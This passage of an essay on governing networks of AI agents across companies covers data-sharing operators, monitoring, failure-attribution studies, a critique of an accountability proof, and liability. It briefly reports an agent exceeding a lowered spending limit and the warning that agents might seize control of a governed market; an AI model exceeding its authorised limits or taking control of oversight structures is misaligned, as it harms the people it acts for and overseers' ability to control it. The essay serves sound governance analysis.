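Companies must agree on terms, including what ordinary words mean. "Deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to different companies, and a form with fixed fields won't reveal the difference. The terms should also cover joint tests, incident reports and disputes, because one company can't undo a deal or retrieve data that another already has. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal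 above the new limit, and the buyer has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would give the buyer time to cancel.

Finally, an operator must have the authority to act on the totals. The database supplier can slow or reject calls because they all pass through its system. An industry body that only collects reports would have to ask each company to cut its use, which may take too long during an overload.

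### What companies can safely share

Detailed records can reveal trade secrets. An insurer's searches for repair prices, for example, might show competitors how many claims it received after a storm. Records can also expose customers' private information. Reid and colleagues point out that agents disclose such information through useful behaviour, such as explaining why someone can't attend a meeting, and that a pattern of refusals can reveal what an agent is trying to hide.

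Competition law also complicates monitoring, because companies can use data on rivals' prices and sales to keep prices high. The same data may be necessary to detect this. A sensible arrangement is for companies to send detailed records to an independent operator, which publishes only totals.

Even totals can reveal too much in a small group. If two companies share a service and the operator reports 700 calls, a company that made 300 can work out that its rival made 400. With ten companies, each learns only the combined total of the other nine. The operator could instead publish only a warning when demand passes 90% of capacity, which is enough for companies to know when to slow their agents.

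Companies don't always need to pool their raw data. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer records. Cryptographic methods can also let an agent prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. But an investigator reconstructing a failure may still need to see the full records, so the terms should state who can open them and when.

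### Why one company's restraint may fail

A company that limits its own agents bears the whole loss, while everyone who uses the resource shares the benefit. In the earlier example of a renewable stock, four agents each took 3 units a round from a stock that could replace only 10. If each agent belonged to a different company and three companies kept taking 3 units, the fourth would have to cut its take to 1 to keep the stock steady. If the others responded by taking 3.5 each, the stock would shrink even with the fourth taking nothing.

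Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint doesn't solve the problem, because less careful competitors take what the careful company leaves. That conclusion is probably too strong for a company that accounts for most of the demand, since reducing its own use could be enough. It fits better where there are many small users.

Safety checks can create the same disadvantage. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) warns that checks make agents slower and more expensive, so customers may choose agents without them. It suggests safety certificates that let careful companies charge more, but acknowledges that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Certificates also help only if customers value safety, and much of the harm from an overloaded service falls on other people.

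### Proposals for open environments

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are concerned that general intelligence could first appear in a network of specialised agents, with no single agent capable enough to cause alarm. They propose four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. No layer has to be perfect, as long as the layers don't all fail for the same reasons.

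Tests and sandboxes exist for individual agents, but the measures that would govern agents as a group are much less developed, as this selection shows. These assessments come mainly from Reid and colleagues' 2026 report.

| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identities linked to legal owners | Technical standards, and some payment systems that recognise agents | A widely trusted body to issue identities |
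| Reputation scores | Early registries | A system that resists fake identities and inflated praise |
| Circuit breakers | Halts within one market or platform | A way to halt activity across platforms |
| Monitoring of the whole network | Research methods | An operator with access to enough of the data |
| Charges for harm to other users | Taxes in other fields that work on the same principle | A reliable way to price an agent's effects |

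Mastercard's Agent Pay, a payment system that launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Such a system identifies agents only to its participants. It is also legally unclear what protection an operator would have if it used a circuit breaker to halt other companies' business.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate charges with the example of a shared database that agents search for information. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a higher fee for repetitive entries than for new ones. But repetition can be useful, such as when two sources confirm the same fact, so setting the fee would require a good measure of each entry's value.

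Most of these proposals would bring agents into a controlled market. Agents would need a registered identity to enter, and the market would control their contact with the outside world. Agents inside would be subject to shared rules, while those that stayed outside would remain ungoverned. Whoever ran the market would have great power, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful companies or the agents themselves could take control of it. They acknowledge that many of the measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

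### Tracing a failure to its cause

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may not find the cause of a failure. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but the decisive step may be hard to identify. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many reasonable actions together.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much complete records help in tracing failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which was a single agent made of several modules. Experts labelled the agent or module responsible for each failure and the step at which it became unavoidable. A language model then tried to identify both from the records, with access to the correct answer to the original task.

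| What the model could use | Found the right agent | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records, including what each agent received | 66% | 30% |
| Full records, and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

When the model had full records but not the correct answer, its accuracy fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step. This condition is closer to an investigation in which nobody yet knows what the agents should have done. Some of the models Chen and colleagues compared, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so current models may do better. An investigator missing one company's entire log would probably be less accurate.

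No single figure summarises progress since then. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on Who&When, an older set of failed runs, the original study found the right step in 25.5% of cases in one part of the set and 8.8% in the other. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) improved on the previous best results by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points. Its method traces information back from the failed result, looks for loops in which agents make no progress, and selects up to four suspects. A language model then judges whether correcting each suspect would have prevented the failure.

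Tracing a failure is much easier when only one agent is involved. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of a test on a newer set, Who&When Pro, because accuracy on them was already close to its maximum. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built Who&When Pro by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. Every case therefore has a decisive step, so high accuracy on the set wouldn't show that a method can recognise harm that has no decisive step. Scores also need a baseline, because a method can gain accuracy by guessing the positions where errors usually occur.

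Assigning responsibility is difficult partly because researchers define the "decisive" error differently. Suppose a repair shop's agent sends an invoice with the wrong price, and the insurer's assessment agent, whose job includes checking prices, pays it. Liao and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here is the repair shop's invoice. Chen and colleagues would hold the insurer's agent responsible, because they assign responsibility to a checker that misses a recoverable error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts can reasonably disagree and records several views of each failure. Companies that share a system should agree on a definition in their contract terms, because it may determine which of them pays for a failure.

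Some harm has no single decisive step, as the example of the overloaded database shows. The database can handle 600 calls a minute. If ten agents each make 100, removing any one still leaves 900, so correcting a single agent wouldn't have prevented the overload. If each makes 65, removing any one cuts the total from 650 to 585, which the database can handle. All ten agents then count as decisive, and choosing the earliest would blame whichever happened to call first. Better records would make this clearer but would not identify one agent as responsible.

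### Does accountability become impossible?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that sufficiently autonomous agents can make it impossible to divide responsibility properly among individuals, human or artificial. Their proof rests on four conditions:

- Only those who contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome when they acted.
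- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 1.

The claim concerns loops in which people and agents influence each other. For example, a doctor corrects an AI system's recommendation, and the system uses the correction in its next recommendation. Each agent has an autonomy score from 0 to 1. The score is how often the agent takes actions its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest score in the loop.

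The main step in the proof is that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes, those that only the loop's members can affect, with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has n members, their shares can therefore add up to at most

n(1 − Λ).

This total is below 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. For a loop of three, this threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least 10% of the responsibility is left unassigned.

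None of the paper's three examples, as first described, crosses the limit. A medical system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both below the limit of 0.67, and a government office has no loop. The trading system crosses the limit only after Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its agents' autonomy. They simulated 3,000 systems, but acknowledge that the simulations test only whether the model is internally consistent.

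The arithmetic follows from the bound on foresight, but the bound is wrong. Suppose the loop either fails or doesn't, and nobody outside it can affect which. A person's probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 1, but if Λ is 0.7, the bound limits each to 0.3, for a total of at most 0.6. The mistake seems to come from ignoring how common an outcome is. A formula in the paper's appendix includes this frequency, but the main proof omits it. If a database overloads on 90% of days, anyone with access to its history can foresee an overload, however independent the agents are.

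The condition on foresight is also too strict for ordinary accidents. Even with no AI involved, a driver whose carelessness has a 1% chance of causing a crash could, under this condition, bear at most 1% of the responsibility for it. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have recognised and avoided the risk, even if harm was unlikely.

Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the problem disappears if responsibility can belong to a group, so their paper doesn't establish that accountability becomes impossible. Their argument is more useful as a reason to question the assumption that responsibility for every harm must divide neatly among individuals, an assumption the database example already makes doubtful.

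### Duties in advance and blame afterwards

Companies can avoid some disputes by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its actions. In the database example, the supplier sets the limits and knows its capacity and number of customers, so it should have to keep the sum of the limits within capacity. Each company would have to keep its agent within its limit, preserve its records and report incidents. If all ten agents comply and the database still overloads, the supplier is responsible, and nobody needs to work out which call caused the overload.

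Duties set in advance work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen. A company could also fulfil all of them and still harm a customer, who would then need another route to compensation. The prospect of blame afterwards gives companies a reason to act on risks that the rules missed. But blame depends on tracing the harm to the agent that caused it, and a method that is right in 66% of cases identifies the wrong agent in about a third. Dismissal and liability don't deter agents, so penalties have to fall on their owners.

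Under joint and several liability, when a harm can't be divided among the parties responsible, a court can hold each of them liable for all of it. This protects the victim, but a company that made 1% of the calls might have to pay for all the damage if the others can't. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable without dividing the blame among its employees. Agents from ten companies don't form a firm with its own money, so the companies would need to create a fund or buy insurance together. A reasonable system would set duties in advance for known risks such as overload, penalise proven breaches, and use a shared fund to cover harm that nobody can trace to a particular company.

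Official guidance covers parts of this problem. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned of errors spreading between agents, but it imposes no duties. Reid and colleagues also cite its finding that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail.

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on providers, which develop them, and deployers, which use them. As adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and, where relevant, to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. However, a provider may not have access to the records from other companies that it would need for this analysis.

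Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) recommends, in Tibebu and Shemtaga's summary, that organisations limit risks through design, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Reid and colleagues draw on it for measures that help with groups of agents, such as tracing where data and instructions came from as agents pass them on, and mapping data that crosses borders.

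Tibebu and Shemtaga criticise both the Act and the framework for assuming that someone can always bear meaningful responsibility. This criticism is weaker when a duty falls on a company, because a law can make the company responsible for its agents even if no employee could have foreseen what the agents would do together.
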